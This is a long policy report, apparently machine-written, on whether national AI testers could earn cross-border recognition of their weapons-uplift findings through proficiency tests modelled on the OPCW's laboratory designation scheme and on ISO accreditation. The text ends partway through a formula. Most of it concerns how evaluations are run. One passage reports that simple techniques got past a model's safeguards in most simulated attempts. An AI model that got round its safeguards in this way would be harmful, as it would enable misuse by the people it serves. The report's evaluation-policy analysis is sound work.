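# Proficiency testing of national laboratories as a basis for recognizing AI weapons-uplift findings

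## What is a weapons-uplift finding, and why would one state rely on another's?

Weapons uplift is how much an AI model increases a person's chance of making or using a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapon. An uplift finding is a tester's official conclusion about whether a particular model gives uplift above a stated threshold. Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies that test AI models for such dangers. Each body answers to its own government, but the models it tests are available in many countries at once, for sale or as free downloads.

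The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, reported that non-experts are almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus from scratch with an AI model than with the internet alone. The figure appears in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, Transformer's news account of UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing. Suppose Canada had a law against releasing models that give novices this much help. Canadian officials could ignore the British result, run the test again themselves, or recognize the result. Recognition is one state's decision to act on another's finding without repeating the test.

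Which of these is sensible depends on how likely the British testers are to be right. That is hard to judge from a headline number, because the testers make many decisions in producing it.

### From a threat to a conclusion

A tester starts by specifying who might do what harm. UK AISI's comparison concerned non-experts. A trained virologist might gain much less from the same model, or might gain more because they can better spot a bad answer. The tester also specifies what the person would have without AI, such as the open internet, a textbook or a helpful colleague. Two testers who start with different specifications will get different results even if their later work is flawless.

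The tester then needs tasks, and the cheaper kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems that the model attempts alone. DualChem is a recent chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre to help agencies judge a model's risk, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But uplift is a property of a person using a model, so measuring it requires a human uplift study. This is usually a randomised trial in which some participants get the AI model, others do without, and the tester compares how well they do. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run such trials and found methodological problems at every stage of the work.

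Whether a test finds uplift can depend on the task. The British result was about writing a protocol. In a 2025 trial by the research group Active Site, novices worked at the bench, and the AI models of the time did not help them. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill only partly explained the result. They also found that such advice had become more accurate by 2026. A tester who relied on the 2025 trial today would be using results for models that better ones have since replaced.

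Elicitation comes next. It means getting a model to perform at its best, through prompts, tools, training or more computing time. Competent testers probably differ most easily at this point. Japan's AI Safety Institute gave an unusually frank example in October 2026, when it published a test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. The institute used ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The model has to write working attack code, for a score of up to 16. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61, far below its predecessor's 2.80, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

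That was odd, since others had already warned that the new model was better at attacks. The institute's staff read the logs and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that grades the code, so its work on those tasks had not been scored. They changed three settings that control how the harness, the software that passes tasks and tool results to the model, handles the model's reasoning. The average rose to 8.34, nearly fourteen times the first figure, while the predecessor, retested the same way, reached only 3.37. The institute could not say which of the three changes had raised the score. It had investigated because the first score was so implausible, and it might have missed an error that cut the score by only a third and published the result.

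Even with the right settings, testers must choose how many attempts to allow at each task, and this can change the result a lot. The US figure for GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark was about 9.8, but the American testers ran each task three times and kept the best result, while the Japanese testers ran each task once. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of solving it at least once in three. Both figures are valid, since a single attempt is closer to what a casual user would get and the best of three is closer to what a patient attacker would get.

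Testers also have to choose whether to leave a model's safeguards on. Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, so a test with safeguards on measures the product, while a test with them off measures what the underlying model can do. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of another Chinese model, the testers disabled the safeguards on the closed American models they used for comparison. The case for testing without safeguards is even stronger for open-weight models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests.

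Grading is easy when a machine can do it. ExploitBench, for example, runs the submitted code and records what it achieves. A written biology protocol is harder to grade because someone has to judge whether it would work or try it in a laboratory, and two panels of experts may mark the same text differently.

The threshold, by contrast, is a policy decision that data alone cannot settle. A result such as "almost five times likelier" can describe very different effects. In an invented example, if 2% of novices succeed without AI and 10% succeed with it, the ratio is five and eight more people in every hundred succeed. If the shares are 15% and 75%, the ratio is still five, but sixty more people in every hundred succeed. A state that sets its threshold as a ratio and a state that sets it as a difference could therefore reach opposite findings from identical data. Much of what testers publish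 has no threshold. CAISI (2026), the US testing centre, reported that the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.2 resembled those of Claude Opus 4.6, an American model from February. That comparison is useful, but another government would still have to decide whether Opus 4.6 exceeded its own threshold.

The last step is to draw a conclusion about the world from the score, and testers tend to be cautious about it. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes UK AISI's results as showing what systems can do in controlled tests, not as an assessment of present real-world risk. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a review of biosecurity tests, is mainly about the gap between test results and real-world risk. The Japanese institute pointed out that GLM-5.3 had attacked the JavaScript engine running by itself,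 without the other protections of a real browser. It also warned that failing to see an ability under one set of conditions does not show that the model lacks it.

That warning means the two possible findings differ in how much they depend on the tester. If the finding is that a model can do something dangerous, another state may be able to check much of it directly, since attack code either runs or fails and a sceptic can ask to watch. A finding that a model gives no uplift depends almost entirely on how hard and how skilfully the tester tried, so a state asked to recognise one has much more need to know how good the tester is.

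### The national testers in late 2026

UK AISI dates from 2023 and is among the largest of these bodies. In May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees, who came from British intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its job is to test models and publish the results. It cannot order a company to strengthen a safeguard or delay a release, according to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026). It sees unreleased models only because companies agree to show them.

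The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The federal government now uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Terrill, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, 2026). CAISI is still the more convenient name when discussing the centre's published assessments, because most of them carry it.

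CAISI tests for weapons risks with other agencies through a taskforce it chairs, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* introduced it in November 2024. The founding members included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. They jointly develop tests and assess risks in nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber security. The Energy Department is especially important for nuclear questions because it runs the country's weapons laboratories. Staff at these laboratories can tell whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct, but secrecy law stops them from explaining to most foreigners how they know.

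The European Union's tester is the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. It also supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, so the same institution can evaluate a model and enforce the law against its maker. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has both powers.

These three belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, together with bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The members compare methods and publish joint guidance, but their resources differ greatly. France's institute, INESIA, has written advice for testers short of time, computing power, access and expertise. It recommends that they first settle which decision the test is to inform, then start with light tests and go deeper only where those turn something up. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions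 in AI measurement* (2026) summarises that advice along with the other members' contributions. Germany decided in June 2026 to create its own institute, and India has one outside the Network. China, where companies built both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, is not a member.

### Repeating the test or taking the result on trust

States would have little need to recognize each other's findings if every test were cheap to repeat, and some are. Japan's institute estimated the usage charges for running GLM-5.3 through all 41 tasks at about $679, and the run took about 74 hours. Any government could afford that, but it would need staff who know how to read the logs.

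Chemical and biological findings take more work to check. A human trial needs recruits, a suitable laboratory and months of work, and for a closed model the second tester also needs the company's cooperation, which is itself a matter of dispute. The second tester also can't simply ask for the first one's questions. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should share as much as they can, but it made an exception for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber datasets, because publishing them could enable misuse and let the answers leak into later models' training data. A second state may therefore have to build its own test from scratch. If its result differs, nobody will know at first whether the model or the test caused the difference.

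A state can also act sooner if it relies on another's finding. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and CAISI published its assessment on September 17. On October 2, seven weeks after the release, Japan's institute published a study of the older GLM-5.2 and concluded that advanced attack capabilities had so far spread only to a limited extent among open-weight models. The institute's own test of GLM-5.3, published on October 30, overturned that conclusion. The Japanese testers worked fast by the standards of most laboratories, but a state that waited for their result before acting would have lost six weeks compared with one that recognised the American result.

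Taking every result on trust is also dangerous, partly because results can be wrong. The score of 0.61 came from a capable government tester acting in good faith. If the tester had issued it uncorrected, a state that recognised it would have ranked the more dangerous model below the safer one.

Governments also have reason to question a tester's motives. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists among CAISI's aims in the Network to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". In October 2026 the Trump administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. A government that buys Chinese models may discount what such a body concludes about them,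 even when the body is right. That suspicion would have been misplaced for GLM-5.3, since Z.ai's own figure on ExploitBench was about 8.70, slightly above Japan's. Bias could also run the other way. Wählisch argues that a tester who depends on companies for access may hesitate to criticise them too forcefully, and that would tilt findings towards "no uplift".

### Letting a record decide

Customers of laboratories that analyse water, blood or soil have long faced a version of this problem, because they cannot repeat every analysis and not every laboratory is reliable. One remedy is the interlaboratory comparison, or round robin, in which several laboratories measure the same thing and compare results. The comparison is called a proficiency test when its organiser grades the participants against criteria fixed in advance. Accreditation is a broader judgement, in which an authorised body formally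 confirms that a laboratory is competent to carry out stated kinds of test. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban on those weapons, goes further than most by sending inspection samples only to laboratories that keep passing its proficiency tests.

This report examines a proposal to treat national AI testers in a similar way. An examiner who knows the right answer would give several testers the same model or materials and hide the answer from them. Other states would then use a tester's record on these tests to decide whether to count its uplift findings. Canadian officials weighing the British virus result could ask how UK AISI had done on similar problems, without having to judge the experiment itself or the government behind it.

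No one appears to have set up such a scheme for AI weapons testing. Existing work concerns testing methods. The Network completed its first best-practice guidance in 2026, which covers defining a test's objective, keeping results comparable and improving elicitation. On November 24 NIST released a draft on measuring uplift itself, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and is taking comments until February 22, 2027. Testers who follow the same guidance should become easier to compare, but a test with a known answer would have revealed that the harness at Japan's institute was failing, which written guidance alone would not have done. A chemist can prepare such a test by adding a measured amount of a substance to a clean sample. Nobody has yet shown how to prepare the equivalent for AI, a model whose weapons uplift the examiner knows beforehand.

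## How does the OPCW decide which laboratories may analyse its samples?

Since 1996, the OPCW has given chemists tests with hidden answers. Its inspectors check that states obey the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, and sometimes collect soil, water or other material that may hold traces of one. Bekiroğlu Ataş (2024) explains in *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory* that the OPCW's centre in the Netherlands gives these samples new codes and sends them to designated laboratories, which it has approved for this work. More than one laboratory analyses the same material. Bekiroğlu Ataş runs a designated laboratory for the Turkish health ministry, and many of the others belong to armed forces or defence ministries.

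A laboratory result can amount to an accusation, for example when it shows a nerve agent where a government has denied using one. That government will want to know who did the analysis, but the OPCW does not disclose which laboratories work on which cases, according to its public overview, *Designated Laboratories*. A state therefore can't accept the work of its allies' laboratories and reject everyone else's. It has to judge the list of designated laboratories as a whole, so how laboratories get onto that list matters a great deal.

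### Getting onto the list

Any laboratory in a member state can apply. It must be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the general international standard for testing laboratories, and the accreditation must cover the analysis of chemical warfare agents and related compounds. According to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), the laboratory must also have taken part in at least three of the last five official proficiency tests and done well in the last three it took.

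To meet the standard, a laboratory must earn three A's, or two A's and a B, on its three most recent tests. An A requires identifying every chemical that the examiner added, and a B allows one miss. Recent tests have used seven or eight chemicals each, so a successful laboratory can miss at most one chemical out of more than twenty. Three tests are a small sample, but good grades can't offset a C, which keeps the laboratory from meeting the standard until it has three newer grades.

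The OPCW holds two of these tests a year, usually starting in April and October. Most designated laboratories take only one a year, which is enough because three tests taken a year apart fall within five consecutive tests. Reaching the standard can take much longer than those three tests. Bekiroğlu Ataş's laboratory started taking OPCW tests in 2017, got its accreditation in 2019, and earned its designation in 2024, after A's in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

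Laboratories new to the tests usually start with an easier exercise, the Chemical Analysis Competency Test, and can then enter an official test as trial participants, who do the same work but receive no grade. The OPCW also pairs laboratories so that they can exchange staff for training.

### One test from start to finish

The 58th test ran from October 2025 to March 2026. In July 2025, the OPCW (2025) asked member states to nominate laboratories by September 26, on a form that needs the seal of the country's national authority, so a laboratory can't enter itself. Twenty-five states nominated 32 laboratories, according to the results the OPCW (2026) published in March. Twenty-five of the laboratories took the test for a grade and five took it as a trial.

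The remaining two helped to run it. A laboratory at South Korea's Agency for Defense Development prepared the samples, and Spain's LAVEMA helped to evaluate the reports. The OPCW finds volunteers for these jobs among its designated laboratories and gives them a grade in return. Under its criteria for conducting the tests, that grade was an A if the laboratory's work met the required procedures (OPCW, 1997). The laboratory still has to analyse the samples itself, and it can count only one such A in its last three tests.

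The samples were due to leave South Korea on October 24. Bekiroğlu Ataş describes a typical package as two sets of three samples, for example one set of soil and one of an organic liquid. Each set has a spiked sample, to which the examiner has added known chemicals, a blank of the same kind of soil or liquid without them, and a control containing chemicals for checking the analysis. Under the OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997), the concentration of the added chemicals is 1 to 10 parts per million or higher.

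The blank helps the laboratory tell background chemicals from those the examiner added. Ordinary soil contains thousands of compounds, and equipment can carry residues from an earlier job. If a chemical appears at similar levels in both the spiked sample and the blank, the examiner probably didn't add it, and the laboratory should leave it out of its report.

The laboratory knows the scenario, much as it would in a real investigation, but gets no list of candidate chemicals. The range of possible answers is practically unlimited because the treaty covers whole families of compounds and their breakdown products. Bekiroğlu Ataş notes that one or two of the chemicals in a test are often missing from the databases that laboratories use to look up their measurements, so chemists have to work out those structures from the data.

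The laboratories have 15 calendar days from the arrival of the samples to finish their report. In WiredGov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*, a scientist at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, at Porton Down, described working long hours and weekends.

Each identification must rest on at least two different techniques that agree. Laboratories usually start with a gas chromatograph, which separates a mixture into its components, joined to a mass spectrometer, which breaks up the molecules of each component and measures the masses of the pieces. The pattern of masses is characteristic of the compound. The second technique could be a gentler way of charging the molecules, which tends to keep them whole and so reveals their total mass, or it could use infrared light or nuclear magnetic resonance. The OPCW's *Revised Standard Operating Procedure for Evaluation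 of the Results* (1998) counted two mass spectrometers of different design as one technique, presumably because the second could easily repeat the first's mistake.

The 1998 procedure also set standards for data quality. A compound must leave the gas chromatograph within 20 seconds of the time an authentic specimen takes, and its signal must be more than five times as strong as the background noise. The laboratory must support each measurement with the corresponding measurement from the blank, and an unbroken chain of evidence must connect every reported chemical to the sample it came from. The OPCW has revised its instructions several times since, most recently in April 2025, so today's limits may differ.

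The evaluators are not supposed to know whose work they are reading. Laboratories write their reports in English, under a code number, and leave out their analysts' names. The OPCW's staff check that nothing identifying is left before passing the reports on. Under the 1998 procedure, evaluators could consider only what was in the report. A laboratory could not send corrections after the deadline, and nobody would ask it to explain an unclear passage.

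The OPCW discussed its preliminary evaluation with the participants on February 10, 2026, and gave them two weeks to comment and accept or dispute their grades. It published the final results on March 19. The Spanish laboratory advised on the evaluation, but OPCW staff decided the grades. An outside body, the Dutch accreditation council, has accredited the OPCW Laboratory under ISO/IEC 17043, the standard for organisations that run proficiency tests.

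The published results name every laboratory and list its errors, so anyone can see if an army laboratory missed a trace of mustard gas. Any laboratory that made an error must send the OPCW a report on the cause and what it has done about it before it can take another test.

### What the grades mean

A laboratory gains a point for each chemical the evaluators accept and loses a point for each one it misses. A laboratory that misses one chemical therefore scores two points below a perfect score. The 58th test used seven chemicals.

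| Grade | Chemicals accepted, out of seven | Points | Laboratories in the 58th test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| C | 4 or 5 | 1 or 3 | 3 |
| D | 0 to 3 | −7 to −1 | 2 |
| F | any number, with a false positive | none | 0 |
| F* | report late or missing | none | 0 |

A laboratory fails the whole test if it reports even one false positive, which is a chemical that was not in the sample and could not have formed there. In the 57th test, in 2025, the Algerian gendarmerie's laboratory identified six of the seven chemicals correctly and with good data, which would normally have earned a B. It received an F because it also reported a false positive (OPCW, 2025).

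The OPCW doesn't explain this severity in its criteria, but the scoring system would hardly work without it. Wrong additions don't lose points, so without it a laboratory could list fifty plausible compounds, including all seven real ones, and get an A. In a real case, reporting a nerve agent that isn't there is also worse than missing one. A false report may lead the OPCW to accuse a state of a crime it did not commit, while another laboratory with the same material may still find an agent that the first one missed.

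Evaluators apply the rule strictly. In the sixth test, an Italian laboratory correctly reported two chemicals in the water sample but failed because it also wrongly reported them in the soil sample. Under the 1998 procedure, a laboratory could even fail for naming a substance that was present, if the substance was only a minor impurity and the laboratory had inferred it by misreading the data for something else.

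This rule discourages laboratories from reporting chemicals they are unsure of. A chemist who is fairly sure of a seventh chemical, but not certain, risks dropping from an A to a B by leaving it out and risks an F by including it. Most will leave it out unless the evidence is very strong. The OPCW's tests thus train laboratories to make positive findings that others can rely on, but their negative findings deserve somewhat less confidence. This suits the OPCW because its positive findings are accusations, but it would suit AI testing less well, where negative findings most need a trustworthy tester.

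The OPCW no longer gives a laboratory an F for supporting none of its answers. In the 56th test, a Danish laboratory reported four of the eight chemicals without enough data for any of them, and the OPCW's notice (2025) lists its grade as a D. According to that notice, the OPCW gives an F only for false positives and an F* for late reports. Bekiroğlu Ataş's slides from 2024, however, list "no accepted chemicals" as a reason for an F. That fits the 1998 procedure, under which a laboratory met the basic criteria only if it had properly supported at least one of the added chemicals.

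A D and an F for a false positive both damage a laboratory's record, so the difference between them hardly matters for its designation. The distinction is still sensible, because a laboratory with a D has failed to prove enough, while one with an F for a false positive has reported something untrue.

### Right answers without evidence

The OPCW gives a laboratory credit for identifying a chemical only if the supporting data are sufficient. In the 58th test, Hungary's military laboratory named all seven chemicals correctly, but the evaluators accepted none of them because its data were insufficient. It earned no more points than if it had left all seven blank, and got a D.

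This was an extreme case of a common problem. Of the 25 graded laboratories, 22 named all seven chemicals, but only 12 of those 22 got an A. Of the eight laboratories with a B, only Japan's missed a chemical. The other seven named them all but gave inadequate evidence for one, which in five cases was N-(2-hydroxyethyl)thiomorpholine. If the OPCW had graded only which chemicals the laboratories named, it would have awarded nearly twice as many A's and learned much less about which laboratories could defend a finding to a hostile audience.

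The same principle could apply fairly directly to AI testing. Without the logs, an evaluator could not have known that Japan's first score for GLM-5.3 was wrong, or that another tester had reached a correct score by luck.

Politics seems to have had little effect on the results. Two Russian laboratories, two Chinese, one Iranian and one American took the 58th test, and all six got an A. None of their governments had to rely on a rival, because the samples came from South Korea and the evaluator was Spanish.

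Laboratories in rival countries sometimes prepare or evaluate each other's tests. Britain's Porton Down laboratory prepared the samples for the 56th test, and two Russian laboratories analysed them and got A's, despite the long dispute between the two countries over the 2018 Salisbury poisoning. When the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, took an earlier test, a laboratory of China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences evaluated the reports, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*. In its schedule for 2026, the OPCW (2025) assigned the evaluation of the 59th test to another Chinese laboratory and that of the 60th to Livermore.

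This is probably tolerable because the reports are coded, so an evaluator who wanted to mark down a rival would have to guess which report was the rival's. Participants also see their evaluation before it is final and can object. Any objection could be checked against the record of what the preparing laboratory put in the samples.

### Staying on the list

To stay designated, a laboratory must take part in a test every calendar year. The OPCW withdraws the designation of any laboratory that doesn't. Until 2016 there were no exceptions, which was hard on laboratories that were busy with real samples. The OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015) let the analysis of real samples count instead of a test. The OPCW sends spiked control samples along with the real ones. If a laboratory identifies the chemicals in the controls, writes a satisfactory report and does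 at least as much work as a test would have required, the OPCW may give it an A for the next test. This is probably why Belgium, France and Germany each have an A for the 58th test, although no laboratory from those countries appears in its table of results.

The penalty for a bad grade has become milder. Under the OPCW's *Designation of Laboratories for the Analysis of Authentic Samples* (1998), a laboratory lost its designation if it got a C, a D or a failure, or a second B within three tests. It then needed three good results in a row to regain it. Since 2000 the OPCW has been able to suspend a laboratory instead. A suspended laboratory keeps its designation and can do other work for the organisation, but it receives no samples from inspections or investigations until its last three grades meet the standard again.

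In March 2026 the list had 29 laboratories in 24 states, and the OPCW had suspended four of them. It did not name the four. Its table of grades makes them easy to work out, however, because only four laboratories on the list had a record that fell short over their last three graded tests:

- the Indian Institute of Chemical Technology, with C, C and B
- the chemical school of Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, also with C, C and B
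- a laboratory of the Polish armed forces, with A, A and C
- Romania's defence research centre, with D, C and B

Regaining eligibility is slow. The Indian, Japanese and Romanian laboratories each have a B as their latest grade, so they need A's in the next two tests they take. If they take both tests in 2026, they will have to wait for the results of the 60th test, which the OPCW plans to discuss with participants in February 2027. The Polish laboratory is further from regaining eligibility because its latest grade is still a C. It identified all seven chemicals with good data in the 58th test, but it received no grade because it was a trial participant.

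Algeria's laboratory, which got the F in 2025, was no longer on the list of March 2026. It had joined only in July 2024 (OPCW, 2024). The list includes no reason for its absence, which either the false positive or a change in the laboratory's accreditation could explain.

These numbers may have changed since. The samples for the 59th test were due to go out in April 2026 and those for the 60th on October 16. The OPCW issued its schedule for 2027 and 2028 that same day, and it appears in *OPCW institutional documents*, the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue of the organisation's papers.

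### How the tests took shape

Laboratory testing began before the OPCW existed. While states were still ratifying the treaty, a Preparatory Commission worked out the rules and ran a series of round robins. It used the third as a trial proficiency test, and the grading criteria referred to its results as a guide to scoring. Two official tests followed in 1996. The treaty came into force in April 1997, and member states adopted the Commission's criteria in May. The OPCW named its first seven designated laboratories in November 1998.

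The early results were erratic, even for laboratories that are now among the best. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Samples* (2000) lists the grades of the 13 laboratories designated by August 2000. Three of them, from Britain, Russia and the Czech Republic, failed the second test, and the Russian one also failed the fourth. The German laboratory got C's in its first two tests. Only a few laboratories, including Finland's, got an A in every test they took.

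Better chemistry and clearer rules must both have contributed to the later improvement. In the first tests, a laboratory could not know exactly how much data would satisfy the evaluators. After the third test, the evaluators recommended more precise requirements, and the OPCW wrote them into the 1998 procedure with the help of a Dutch and a Finnish laboratory. The new text settled many small points that had evidently caused arguments. For example, chemists sometimes write just "propyl" for a group of three carbon atoms that can attach to a molecule in either a straight or a branched form. Under the new rules, evaluators would read "propyl" as the straight form, so a laboratory that meant the branched one would be wrong.

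The sixth test, which ran from September 1999 to January 2000, had a problem with its samples that better rules for participants could not have prevented. The samples were soil, water and an organic liquid, spiked with seven chemicals in total. According to the OPCW's *Evaluation of the Results of the Sixth Official Proficiency Test* (2000), 24 laboratories took part and 20 qualified for a score. None of the 20 identified every added chemical with the required data, and no laboratory reported one of the two chemicals in the soil. The Polish laboratory that had prepared the samples found that this chemical had broken down in the soil and become undetectable within two days of dispatch.

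The assigned value, the result that graders treat as correct, was therefore wrong before most participants began work. Four laboratories had reported compounds that the missing chemical left behind. The other 16 had reported neither the chemical nor these compounds, and each would have lost a point under the normal rules. Participants objected, and the Director-General, unusually, asked a group of scientific advisers to review the results. The advisers proposed that the four should gain a point and that the others should neither gain nor lose one. On this basis, two laboratories, from Finland and the Netherlands, got A's. Four more found all six surviving chemicals but still got a B.

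The OPCW said the accident had probably made this test more realistic than earlier ones, since chemicals break down in real samples too. But it did not want the accident repeated, because it had no clear way to grade the result. Any examiner faces a similar conflict, because the more closely a test resembles a real case, the harder it is to be sure of the right answer.

Three of the 12 laboratories then designated, from China, South Korea and the Czech Republic, got C's. Under the 1998 rules, all three would have lost their designation. The OPCW showed the participants a draft of the results in March 2000 but issued the final version only after its Executive Council, on which member states sit, had agreed new guidelines in June. The three laboratories were the first to be suspended instead. The Chinese laboratory and the South Korean agency have long since recovered. The agency prepared the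 samples for the 58th test, and the Chinese laboratory was chosen to evaluate the 59th.

The OPCW has since added a second official programme, with its own designation, for biomedical samples such as blood or urine from people who may have been exposed. A third, for toxins produced by living things (biotoxins), is still in preparation. Between 2016 and 2024, the OPCW held seven biotoxin exercises and one trial proficiency test. A second trial ran from August 2025 to March 2026, with ricin, a poison from castor beans, as the only target.

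The OPCW (2026) graded 26 laboratories in that second trial. It gave 21 an A, three a B and two a D, and none reported a false positive. The grades had a different meaning in this trial because there was only one toxin to find. A laboratory got an A for detecting it in every spiked sample and a B for missing it in one. The OPCW prepared the samples and evaluated the reports without help from assisting laboratories, and the participants agreed on the rules by consensus beforehand. Participation was voluntary and did not affect any laboratory's designation.

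Judging by these grades, many laboratories can already detect ricin and prove it is present, but the OPCW describes the trial as only a second step towards an official test. It has spent ten years on the preparation so far, for substances that do not change from year to year, whereas AI developers replace their models several times a year.

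## How are laboratories scored against each other, and what does a pass prove?

The OPCW has only about thirty laboratories, so it can examine them all itself. Far more laboratories test drinking water, blood, food or steel, too many for a single examiner. Specialist providers run proficiency tests for these laboratories instead. An accreditation body in each country can inspect both the laboratories and the providers, and accreditation bodies in different countries inspect one another.

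### How a foreign result becomes acceptable

Suppose a Lithuanian laboratory reports that a shipment of toys contains hardly any lead, and Canadian officials who have probably never heard of the laboratory have to decide whether to believe the result. They can look up whether the Lithuanian accreditation agency has accredited the laboratory under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard that OPCW laboratories must also meet. An accredited laboratory has probably taken proficiency tests too, and the provider of those tests may itself be accredited under ISO/IEC 17043. Accreditation bodies from other countries have examined the Lithuanian agency against ISO/IEC 17011.

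Until the end of 2025, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), a worldwide association of accreditation bodies, ran the arrangement that linked these checks. The arrangement was meant to spare exporters a new test in every country, or as ILAC (2024) put it, "accredited once, accepted everywhere". On January 1, 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) took over from both ILAC and the International Accreditation Forum, which did similar work for bodies that certify products, people and management systems. According to Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026), existing accreditations remain valid, and the regional groups that support the mutual inspections will continue.

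The arrangement recognizes agencies separately for each kind of work. Global ACI's *Signature Sheet, Global-ACI Mutual Recognition Arrangement* dates the Lithuanian agency's recognition to January 2018 for laboratory testing and July 2019 for certifying people. Because the signatories are accreditation bodies rather than governments, Canadian officials would have to accept the Lithuanian result only if Canada's own rules required it. This is presumably why Global ACI wants regulators to refer to the arrangement in their laws.

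Proficiency tests play a smaller part in this chain than in the OPCW's scheme. Under ILAC's P9 policy, a laboratory must take part in proficiency tests or other interlaboratory comparisons when these are available, appropriate and necessary given the risks of its work. The laboratory must plan its participation, and the accreditation body must assess the plan before granting accreditation. A laboratory with high staff turnover, an unstable method or results that may be used in court would normally need more tests than one that does simple work with the same people every year.

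P9 has no equivalent of the OPCW's three A's. When a laboratory does badly, the accreditation body must check that the laboratory has promptly dealt with the cause, but each body decides for itself how to treat a laboratory that keeps doing badly. This discretion is hard to avoid because the policy has to suit fields as different as blood analysis and concrete testing. As a result, a foreign regulator can learn little about a laboratory's scores from its accreditation certificate, and the Canadian officials would have to ask for the scores separately.

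A laboratory can gain accreditation without taking a proficiency test if none is available for its work. It must then justify another way of checking its results, and the accreditation body must verify that this works. ILAC counts a test as available only if it has already been developed, so this route is open to laboratories in new fields, presumably including AI evaluation. The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 17043 also broadened its terms beyond laboratories to cover every type of body that assesses whether something meets a requirement, according to a draft policy from UKAS (2026), the British accreditation body.

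### Comparisons without a pass mark

The instruments that measure lead in toys need calibration, and a good calibration can be traced to a national metrology institute. These institutes maintain their countries' standards for quantities such as mass, length and light. They have their own mutual recognition arrangement, which the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) established on October 14, 1999, according to CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group* (2016).

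AIST's *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement*, a guide from the Japanese research organisation that includes the country's metrology institute, explains how the arrangement works. Each institute declares what it can measure and how well. It must also run a quality system, let other institutes review its work and take part in international comparisons of those quantities. Approved declarations go into a public database kept by BIPM, an intergovernmental bureau in France. BIPM's page *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities* puts the total at 26,436 declarations from 262 participants.

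In a key comparison, the institutes all measure the same object or material, and the organisers calculate a reference value, usually from the participants' own results. The published report gives each institute's distance from that value and the uncertainty of that distance, with no pass or fail grade. Two users can rightly make different decisions from the same report if one needs two countries' measurements to agree within 1% and the other needs them to agree within 0.01%. The same design might suit governments that set different thresholds for weapons uplift, because each could apply its own threshold to a single published comparison.

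Comparing laboratories takes a lot of work. In 2016, CIPM counted almost 1,400 comparisons. The database now lists 2,078, including 1,292 key comparisons, and is still growing. On November 30, 2026, BIPM announced the final report of a comparison between just two institutes, China's and Malaysia's, of their measurements of the brightness of light sources.

### Scores for measured quantities

Ordinary proficiency tests do grade the participants, and where the OPCW asks for the names of chemicals, most of them ask for a number. ISO 13528 is the international standard on the statistics of these tests, and GSO, the Gulf states' standards body, also distributes it. The most common score is the z-score:

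z = (x − X) / σ

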